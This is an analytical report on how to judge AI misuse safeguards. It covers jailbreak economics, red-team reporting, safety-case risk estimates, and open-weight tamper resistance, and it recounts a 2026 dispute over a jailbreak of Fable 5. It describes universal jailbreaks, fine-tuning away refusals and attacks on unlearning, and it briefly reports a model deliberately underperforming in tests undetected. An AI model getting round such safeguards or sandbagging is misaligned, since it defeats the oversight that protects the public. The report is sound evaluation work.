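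An attacker with little skill might never succeed at something that takes an expert seven hours. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards partly to stop people with moderate skills and few resources from attacking poorly protected targets on a large scale. Against this group, increasing the expert work required from minutes to hours could provide most of the protection. The increase would matter far less against an intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group, which can pay experts for weeks.

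OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. It reports that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 had a recall (the share of harmful examples caught) of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, on examples that OpenAI had chosen to be difficult. If the system had a 19.4% chance of missing each harmful step in a cyberattack, independently of the others, it would miss ten in a row only about once in 13 million tries.

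But this sum, like the 3/n rule, wrongly assumes independence, in this case between the safeguard's errors. A universal jailbreak makes the system miss one step after another for the same reason. OpenAI's argument works well against people who have to find a new trick for every step, but not against anyone who has a jailbreak like those UK AISI found, which kept working throughout long tasks. OpenAI recognizes this difference and concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks.

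Even an expensive jailbreak may be cheap to use. The first person to find one pays for the search, and everyone that person shares it with gets it for nothing. How much protection the cost provides therefore depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working. Suppose an attacker needs time S to find a jailbreak, uses it for time L until the developer blocks it, and then starts looking for another. The attacker has access for this share of the time:

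L / (S + L)

If finding a jailbreak takes six hours and the developer needs a week to block it, the attacker has access about 97% of the time. The share falls to 9% if the search takes five days and the developer blocks the jailbreak within 12 hours. Searches may get faster as attackers improve, or slower because attackers could lose their accounts to bans. Red-teaming measures the search time, but the time until a jailbreak is blocked depends on monitoring and repair, which a test before release can't fully measure. Anthropic promises to "move quickly" if a universal jailbreak becomes public, but it doesn't give a time, and it may take longer to notice a jailbreak that attackers keep secret.

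Making a model harder to jailbreak provides protection if the developer also finds and blocks jailbreaks quickly. A developer that relies on this argument should publish how long jailbreaks take to find and how long they take to block.

### What a test report should state

A report of failed attacks should state who attacked, for how long, what they were allowed to do, what counted as success and which version of the system they faced. It should also state how well the model still worked under any jailbreak that succeeded. This can help the developer's case, because a jailbreak that makes the model much less capable may be of little use to an attacker.

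A developer could provide all of this in one paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> From October 5 to 30, six specialists who had each broken at least two similar systems spent 600 hours attacking version 3.1 of the public product, including all classifiers. They used ordinary paid accounts, could automate their attacks, and could open a new account after a ban. Before the test, we defined success as completing at least seven of ten listed tasks with one technique. The best technique completed three. On those three tasks, the model did about as well as it does without safeguards. We changed one classifier on November 2, and nobody has repeated the test since.

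The paragraph includes a partly successful attack and a later change to the system, and some readers would find it less reassuring than "no universal jailbreaks in 600 hours". But a customer could learn from it that the test used realistic access, that one technique already worked on three tasks, and that nobody had tested the version now on sale. Another team could also repeat the test if the developer kept version 3.1 available.

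## From test results to an estimate of risk

Suppose a developer reports that skilled testers needed three days to get each harmful answer out of its model. Whether the model is safe enough to release depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how long they would keep trying and how much damage a successful attempt would do. A safety case sets out that reasoning by dividing a top claim about risk into narrower claims and giving evidence for each one. Critics can then challenge individual steps. If someone showed that the testers had attacked an older version of the system, for example, the top claim might still be true, but the test would no longer support it.

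### Inability and containment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case that Google DeepMind's approach allows. An inability case uses tests of the model's capabilities to support an absence claim. A red-teamed case uses attacks on the safeguards to support a blocking or cost claim.

The simplest argument from red-teaming is that outsiders would fail to misuse the model because the developer's own staff tried and failed. Shah and colleagues call this argument naive, since a real attacker may put in much more effort. To compensate, they propose telling testers exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the safeguards during the test. They would also keep the testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. Even then, they write, red-teaming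 measures how difficult a capability is to reach, and relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### From hours of effort to expected damage

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate risk from test results. It follows an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm per year, measured, for example, in deaths or dollars.

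The developer first chooses the attackers and the route to harm to assess. The attackers in the paper are novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts write harmful requests that represent the stages of the route. They withhold these requests from the team that builds the safeguards, which might otherwise tune the system to them.

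Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests. They can take the requests in any order, reword them or split them up. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the model would give without safeguards. The result for each red-teamer is a curve showing how many requests the model had fulfilled for that person after a given number of hours.

Banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them keep their accounts and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try.

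The developer combines the curves to estimate E(r), the extra time a novice needs to get r requests past the safeguards. If a novice with unrestricted access would make Q requests per day, work that takes r/Q days without safeguards takes r/Q + E(r) days with them. The novice then has the same chance of success, but reaches it later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

The annual risk follows from three quantities:

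risk = a × D × average chance of success

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The average is over the different lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk once with the safeguarded assistant and once with no assistant, and the difference is the assistant's uplift. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unrestricted one, apparently by mistake.)

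Both calculations use the same number of attempts, so safeguards reduce the risk only by making more attackers run out of time before they succeed.

### A hypothetical example

The paper doesn't print values for these inputs, so all the numbers in this example are hypothetical:

- Novices make 25 attempts per year, and each success causes $1 billion in damage.
- Of these novices, 80% give up after one month and 20% after six months.
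- Without the assistant, a novice has a 0.05% chance of success after one month. The chance grows with the square of the time spent, so it reaches 1.8% after six months.
- The unrestricted assistant makes the work five times as fast, and the novice needs one answer from it per day.
- The safeguards add three days to each request.
- The developer won't release the assistant if it adds more than $100 million per year in expected damage.

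Without safeguards, the assistant makes the novice five times as fast. The safeguards stretch work that would then take one day to four days, so the novice works 1.25 times as fast as with no assistant at all.

| Situation | Success after one month | Success after six months | Average chance | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.05% | 1.8% | 0.4% | $100 million | – |
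| No safeguards | 1.25% | 45% | 10% | $2.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Three days per request | 0.08% | 2.8% | 0.625% | $156 million | $56 million |
| One and a half days per request | 0.2% | 7.2% | 1.6% | $400 million | $300 million |

At three days per request, the damage added by the assistant is well within the developer's limit. If attackers find a method that halves that time, a day's work takes two and a half days, and the novice works twice as fast as without the assistant. The added damage then rises more than fivefold, to three times the limit.

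These figures can also be put into the inequality for safeguard claims. The largest allowed increase in the average chance of success, e, is the $100 million limit divided by 25 attempts and $1 billion per success, or 0.4 percentage points. The actual increase is 0.225 points in the first case and 1.2 points in the second.

The result also depends on whether each request takes attackers separate effort. Suppose a novice needs one month to find a universal jailbreak and can then use the assistant freely. Those who give up after a month get no help from the assistant, but those who continue for six months have five months of unrestricted access and a 31% chance of success. The assistant then adds about $1.5 billion per year. Halving the search to two weeks raises this to about $1.9 billion, a much smaller proportional change, because the most persistent attackers were already finding a jailbreak.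 The paper's hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has discovered, to stop them from continuing to work.

### The inputs that matter most

Only E(r) comes from attacks on the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' persistence and the chance of success without the assistant. They also use capability test results to estimate how much the unrestricted assistant would help.

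The estimate is proportional to the number of attempts and to the damage. If there were 250 attempts per year instead of 25, the assistant in the example would add $562 million at three days per request. Small errors in other inputs can matter as much. If the unrestricted assistant made the work six times as fast instead of five, it would add $125 million and exceed the limit.

The risk also depends on how long attackers persist. In every row of the table, 90% of the risk comes from the one in five attackers who continue for six months, so a survey that left them out would miss most of it.

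A developer could avoid estimating the number of attempts and the damage by setting its limit relative to the existing risk. In the example, the assistant with three-day safeguards raises that risk by 56%, whatever those two numbers are. But a relative limit can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, and using one still means assuming that the assistant's release doesn't lead more people to try.

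### Do the testers represent real attackers?

Clymer and colleagues assume that red-teamers are, on average, better at evading safeguards than individual novices. The developer they describe hires people with a record of such work, pays them bonuses for succeeding and drops those who perform much worse than the rest. The red-teamers should not own shares in the company, since that might make them reluctant to delay a release.

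This probably makes the testers better than a typical novice working alone. But a novice who finds a jailbreak online benefits from the skill of whoever posted it. The paper therefore recommends that red-teaming continue after release, with testers searching social media and black markets and buying jailbreaks on a novice's budget. The developer it describes also runs a public bounty.

These measures can't reveal a jailbreak that a skilled criminal group keeps secret. Such a group also falls outside the paper's definition of a novice, so the calculation would leave out any damage the group did. A developer worried about criminal groups or governments would need a separate calculation for those attackers, and would have more trouble hiring testers who were clearly more skilled than them.

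### Are the expert estimates usable?

Successful large-scale attacks are rare, so experts have few cases to help them estimate how many people attempt them. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry write that it is often unclear whether people concerned about malicious use misjudge how likely and severe it is.

Estimates of how much a model helps also need better evidence. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, accept that existing biology benchmarks can measure a model's knowledge, but argue that a safety case also needs measures that account for real-world risk. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure directly how much more harm people could do with a model than with conventional tools. Such trials could replace some of the guesswork about how much faster a novice would work, but they wouldn't show how many novices want to cause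 harm.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution when the result depends heavily on the model's details. Developers can choose pessimistic inputs, but if they do this for every input, they may raise alarms about AI systems that pose little risk.

That caution applies to the example because it is so sensitive. A developer couldn't responsibly tell the public that its model adds $56 million in damage per year. But it could use the same calculation to learn that a faster jailbreak would push the estimate over the limit, and decide in advance what to do if one appeared. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper, presents the method as one path among several. A developer might also argue that society can withstand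 the new capability, for example because defenders have strengthened critical infrastructure.

### Do the layers fail independently?

If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. Errors are seldom independent, because a request that looks innocent to one safeguard may look innocent to the other. If m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

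m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the share of requests that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. If both miss exactly the same requests, the second adds nothing and the share is 10%.

OpenAI tries to reduce this correlation by training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers and the later checks on conversations. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 got past all the layers that should have blocked the answers.

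Some components that look like separate layers depend on each other. In OpenAI's monitoring system, a fast classifier flags conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower AI system then decides whether to block the answer. The system blocks a harmful answer only if both stages catch it. If the classifier flags 95% of harmful answers and the second stage recognizes 90% of those, together they block 85.5%. The recall that OpenAI publishes is for the two stages combined, so it already includes this effect.

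Clymer and colleagues mostly avoid assuming that refusals and classifiers fail independently, because their testers attack the two together. The results therefore show when a jailbreak defeats both.

### Can repairs arrive before the harm?

The imaginary developer keeps testing after release and promises to act within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit. It can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

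The paper tests whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. The paper acknowledges that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and leaves such fast attacks as an open problem.

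This limits the argument most in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. An attacker still has to use such an exploit against real targets, but that doesn't have to take months. In the hypothetical example, the unrestricted assistant adds $2.4 billion in harm per year. If the harm began immediately, one month without safeguards would add $200 million, twice the annual limit.

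The argument works better for biological weapons, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Even there, a repair has to stop new versions of the jailbreak as well as the reported one. Restricting access is more reliable, and Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June shows that a developer can do it, although the government had forced that decision.

### What newer models change

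Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model behaves in tests as it will after release. They defended this assumption in 2025 by arguing that a model was unlikely to have goals that involved helping novices cause harm, and that models didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing. OpenAI's finding that Astra can deliberately underperform without detection weakens the second argument, but the first doesn't depend on how well a model can fake.

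Another premise is that the assistant can increase the risk only by helping novices. The paper supports this partly by stating that its assistant can't cause large-scale harm by itself. A developer couldn't assume this of a model as capable as Astra. OpenAI treats unauthorized actions by the model as a second route to severe harm and monitors for them separately. A safety case for Astra would therefore need another branch covering such actions, with its own evidence.

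### What developers have published

It is unclear whether any developer has published a complete case of this kind for a model on sale. OpenAI has published several parts of such a case. Its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra each summarize an internal Safeguards Report, which the company's Safety Advisory Group used in recommending release. OpenAI leaves out details that might help attackers.

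| Part of the argument | Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer | OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Novices with less than $30,000 | Small and well-resourced groups, and the model itself |
| Harm | One route, left unspecified | In cybersecurity, a self-spreading exploit, disruption of critical infrastructure or a multibillion-dollar attack on financial systems |
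| Test results | Time needed for each harmful request | Refusal rates, jailbreaks found and computing time spent searching |
| Estimate of overall risk | Expected damage per year | None |
| Standard for release | A numerical limit | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Response to new jailbreaks | Within one month | A rapid-response program, with no deadline given |

OpenAI's threat model is broader and more realistic than the one in the paper, and OpenAI tested a real product. Four private organizations found no Astra jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for both coverage and preserved ability. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. But the summary leaves out how OpenAI concluded from these results that the remaining risk is small enough, and how much worse they would have had to be for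 it to delay the release. If the internal report contains an estimate of overall risk, OpenAI could publish it without telling attackers how to get past the safeguards.

Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers have a larger safety margin than those for its other models. This is a reason to expect fewer dangerous answers, but it doesn't show how many attackers would still succeed. Anthropic's risk reports would be a natural place for that estimate.

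## Claims about models whose weights are public

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can retrain its classifiers, ban users and restrict access to its assistant. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these options, because the classifiers, account rules and monitoring stay on its servers and it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The weights include the model's trained refusals, but users can remove those by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on a fairly small set of examples.

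The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many people lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but they may not have to do it themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework together.

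When a model's weights are public, v in the inequality for safeguard claims has to include every altered version of the model, A includes everyone who can get a copy, and t has no end. As with stolen weights, blocking a capability no longer protects anyone. The only claims that can still hold are that the capability is absent, that removing the safeguards is costly, or that the model adds nothing to what attackers already have. To support any of these claims, the developer has to test what the model can do after a skilled attacker has retrained it.

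### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, though not enough to build a similar model from scratch.

OpenAI researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its general abilities did not suffer. The researchers also trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version with a web browser and data from experts, and the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking challenges. They compared both versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below High in both fields. They also compared the biology version with open-weight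 models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four further tests, run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

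The cybersecurity training made little difference. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Other methods of eliciting more ability raised scores on the hacking challenges by at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching for flaws in public code could make that many attempts, but so many attempts on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

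OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion rests mostly on a comparison with other open-weight models, but OpenAI retrained only its own. The others could probably have scored higher with the same retraining, so the study may overstate how much gpt-oss added.

The evidence that gpt-oss stays below High is weaker, because an attacker with more training data or better tools might get further than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adding back the documents they had filtered out of the training data might also help. The paper's acknowledgments thank METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, among others, for their feedback but don't indicate whether they agreed with the conclusion.

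In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to support a removal claim by keeping dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first filtered out text on biology topics related to weapons. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. Another version, which used an AI classifier to recheck suspicious documents, needed less than 1% as much computing power as training.

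The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and reasoning, but no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps (updates to the weights) on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also taught the filtered models nothing about the forbidden topics, but it quickly undid the safeguards added later.

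Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied with the question. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes harmful text helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behavior, such as producing toxic language. The tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless topics related to weapons, so they can't show how much filtering would hinder someone trying to make a weapon.

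Some filtering has no visible effect. OpenAI halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing nearly all of it, so this doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But it means a developer who cites data filtering as a safeguard should also report what difference it made.

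### What the filter costs an attacker

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that training for 10,000 steps takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor, so an attacker could undo the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already noted that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

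The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has the retraining data, which may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues used material from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and they expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

For some specialized models, the data needed to restore a missing capability are freely available. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, studied models that learn from protein sequences, most of which are public. They trained models of five sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Training on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance on the two tasks where the team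 measured recovery. For the largest model, this cost at most $80 and used about 0.4% as much data as the original training.

Restoring the model with 3 billion parameters took between three and six times as much computing as restoring one with 650 million. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a similar model with a trillion parameters would cost about $26,000. The cost might be much higher, because it rose faster than size among the smaller models. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "anyone's guess" how the number of steps will change in larger models.

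A claim that filtering the training data kept dangerous knowledge out of a model remains true even if an attacker can cheaply retrain the model, because the attacker has to teach it that knowledge. But the filtering protects people only to the extent that this teaching is difficult, so the claim should come with an estimate of what an attacker would spend on computing and data.

### Safeguards that did not last

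Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget something. If they fail, the claim that they removed the knowledge is usually false, because the model had it all along. Tse and colleagues cite an attack on unlearning methods that needed as few as ten training examples, none related to the subject the model was meant to forget. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the methods must have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

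In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues described their method as the first to hold up under the "rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". Four months later, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues warned against relying too much on safeguards of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues left Tamirisa's method out of their own comparison, citing two other teams' findings that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and less capable.

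In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, one of those teams, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), tested a range of unlearning methods on biological knowledge and successfully attacked every one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining.

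The original tests mostly covered attackers who retrain the model to make it harmful. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used easier, well-known attacks that require no retraining, which nobody had systematically tested against these safeguards. The success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, likewise argues that resistance to harmful retraining is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves have easier options.

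Researchers who test their own defenses tend to miss attacks on hosted models in this way too. The consequences are worse with public weights because the developer can't fix the copies that people already have.

### The strongest open-weight models of 2026

Thinking Machines, an American company, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that nobody can treat refusals as a durable safeguard once the weights are public. The company claims instead that the release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models.

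The company had four outside organizations test Inkling, including FAR.AI for weapons and cybersecurity. It also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to other open-weight models. This is a weaker test than OpenAI's, since the post doesn't mention any further training to make the models better at biology or hacking. The post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the results were.

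Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI goes further than most developers have. It treats malicious fine-tuning tests as necessary before release, and it recommends full publication only if the risk is acceptable even after someone retrains the model to do harm. The framework describes the staged release but doesn't give the test results.

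Government bodies have tested several of the Chinese models for cyber abilities. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model in July before publishing its weights. Between the two releases, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and reported their results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

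| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, out of 41 browser flaws | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the entire attack on the network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a route deliberately left for the attacker, and the testers gave the model its initial access. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

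TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights. These results would support a claim that Kimi K3 is far less dangerous than the best hosted models, but not a claim that it adds nothing to what was already public, since it did better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. At list prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the hosted Claude models. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the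 open-weight models' full abilities, so they are probably somewhat more capable than these results suggest.

### How long a claim stays valid

A test from 2025 is weak evidence about what attackers can do with the same published weights in 2027. Computing gets cheaper, training methods improve, and someone may publish the dataset that an attacker would otherwise have had to build. If restoring an ability costs $1 million today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $31,000 in five years. Better tools can also help attackers without retraining, since even a model trained on filtered data can use dangerous information that a search tool finds.

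Whether a relative claim stays true depends partly on which models it uses as a baseline. If a developer compares its model only with other open-weight models, the baseline can't fall, because nobody can recall those models either. The claim could still become false if a new technique worked much better on this model than on the others. A comparison with a hosted model can more easily become outdated. In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as a stand-in for what attackers could get by jailbreaking o3. If OpenAI later strengthened o3's safeguards or withdrew it, attackers would lose that alternative but keep gpt-oss.

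Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single large step. Suppose ten developers each publish a model in turn, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already public. Each developer could truthfully say it added little, but together they would have raised the chance by ten points. A developer that makes a relative claim therefore also needs an absolute limit.

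Developers could retest old releases when better methods appear. They couldn't withdraw a model that did worse than expected, but they could warn the people who have to defend against it.

### Whether permanent releases need stronger evidence

A wrong claim does more damage if nobody can act on the correction. In the hypothetical example of the novices' assistant, a month without safeguards would add $200 million in damage. If the developer had published the weights, the damage would continue until defenders caught up. After three years it would total $7.2 billion, or 36 times as much. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that an open-weight model count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

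Delaying the release of a model's weights also delays its benefits. Hospitals and companies can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending sensitive data to anyone else. Users can adapt the models to languages and professions that large developers neglect, and no provider can change or discontinue a model they depend on. Defenders can use them to find and fix flaws without asking a competitor or a foreign company for access. Withholding a model provides little protection if attackers already have an equally capable one.

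Safety research benefits too, since much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusals comes from studying public weights. Safeguard claims are also easier to check, because anyone with the necessary hardware can repeat a test on the same weights years later.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights misses the real problem, because fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from hosted models. Researchers had done this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Hosting alone therefore doesn't protect a model whose users can retrain it, but a company that hosts fine-tuning can monitor what customers do and cut them off. For this reason, Thinking Machines treats hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage between ordinary hosted access and publishing the weights.

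The strength of the evidence required should depend on how the model compares with what is already public. For a model well behind other open-weight models, a modest set of comparisons may be enough. If a model would become the most capable open-weight model in a dangerous field, skilled outsiders should have time to retrain it and report what it can do before the developer publishes the weights. A developer that waits can still release the weights later and can give defenders and researchers early access in the meantime, as Z.AI did. Thinking Machines proposes moving from each stage to the next only when the evidence supports it, but it has not yet decided what evidence would be enough.

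## How reports of broken safeguards are handled

A developer that hosts its model can respond to a reported failure by strengthening the safeguard or withdrawing the model. It first has to judge how serious the failure is, and outsiders may judge it differently. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one report that Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks.

### The dispute over Fable 5

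Anthropic and the Trump administration already distrusted each other. Anthropic had tried to bar the Pentagon from using its models to control autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials also worried about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls even before Fable's release. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also suggests that the jailbreak wasn't the only motive for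 what followed.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and it had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials later complained that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order. President Trump had signed the order a week before the release. In it, he asked developers to give the government new models 30 days before releasing them to the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

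Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots as evidence. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It added that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. This could still count as a jailbreak under OpenAI's definition, which covers prompts that defeat a model's trained refusals.

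Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing the new model and found what they described as a way past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

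Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

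The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the directive to suspend access to Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

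Critics also attacked the procedure. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technologies. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress never designed those powers for publicly accessible AI systems. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one.

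Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which in the inequality means that e is zero and A includes every attacker. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could instead change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". No test could show whether a safeguard meets that standard. By June 16 the talks had reached an impasse.

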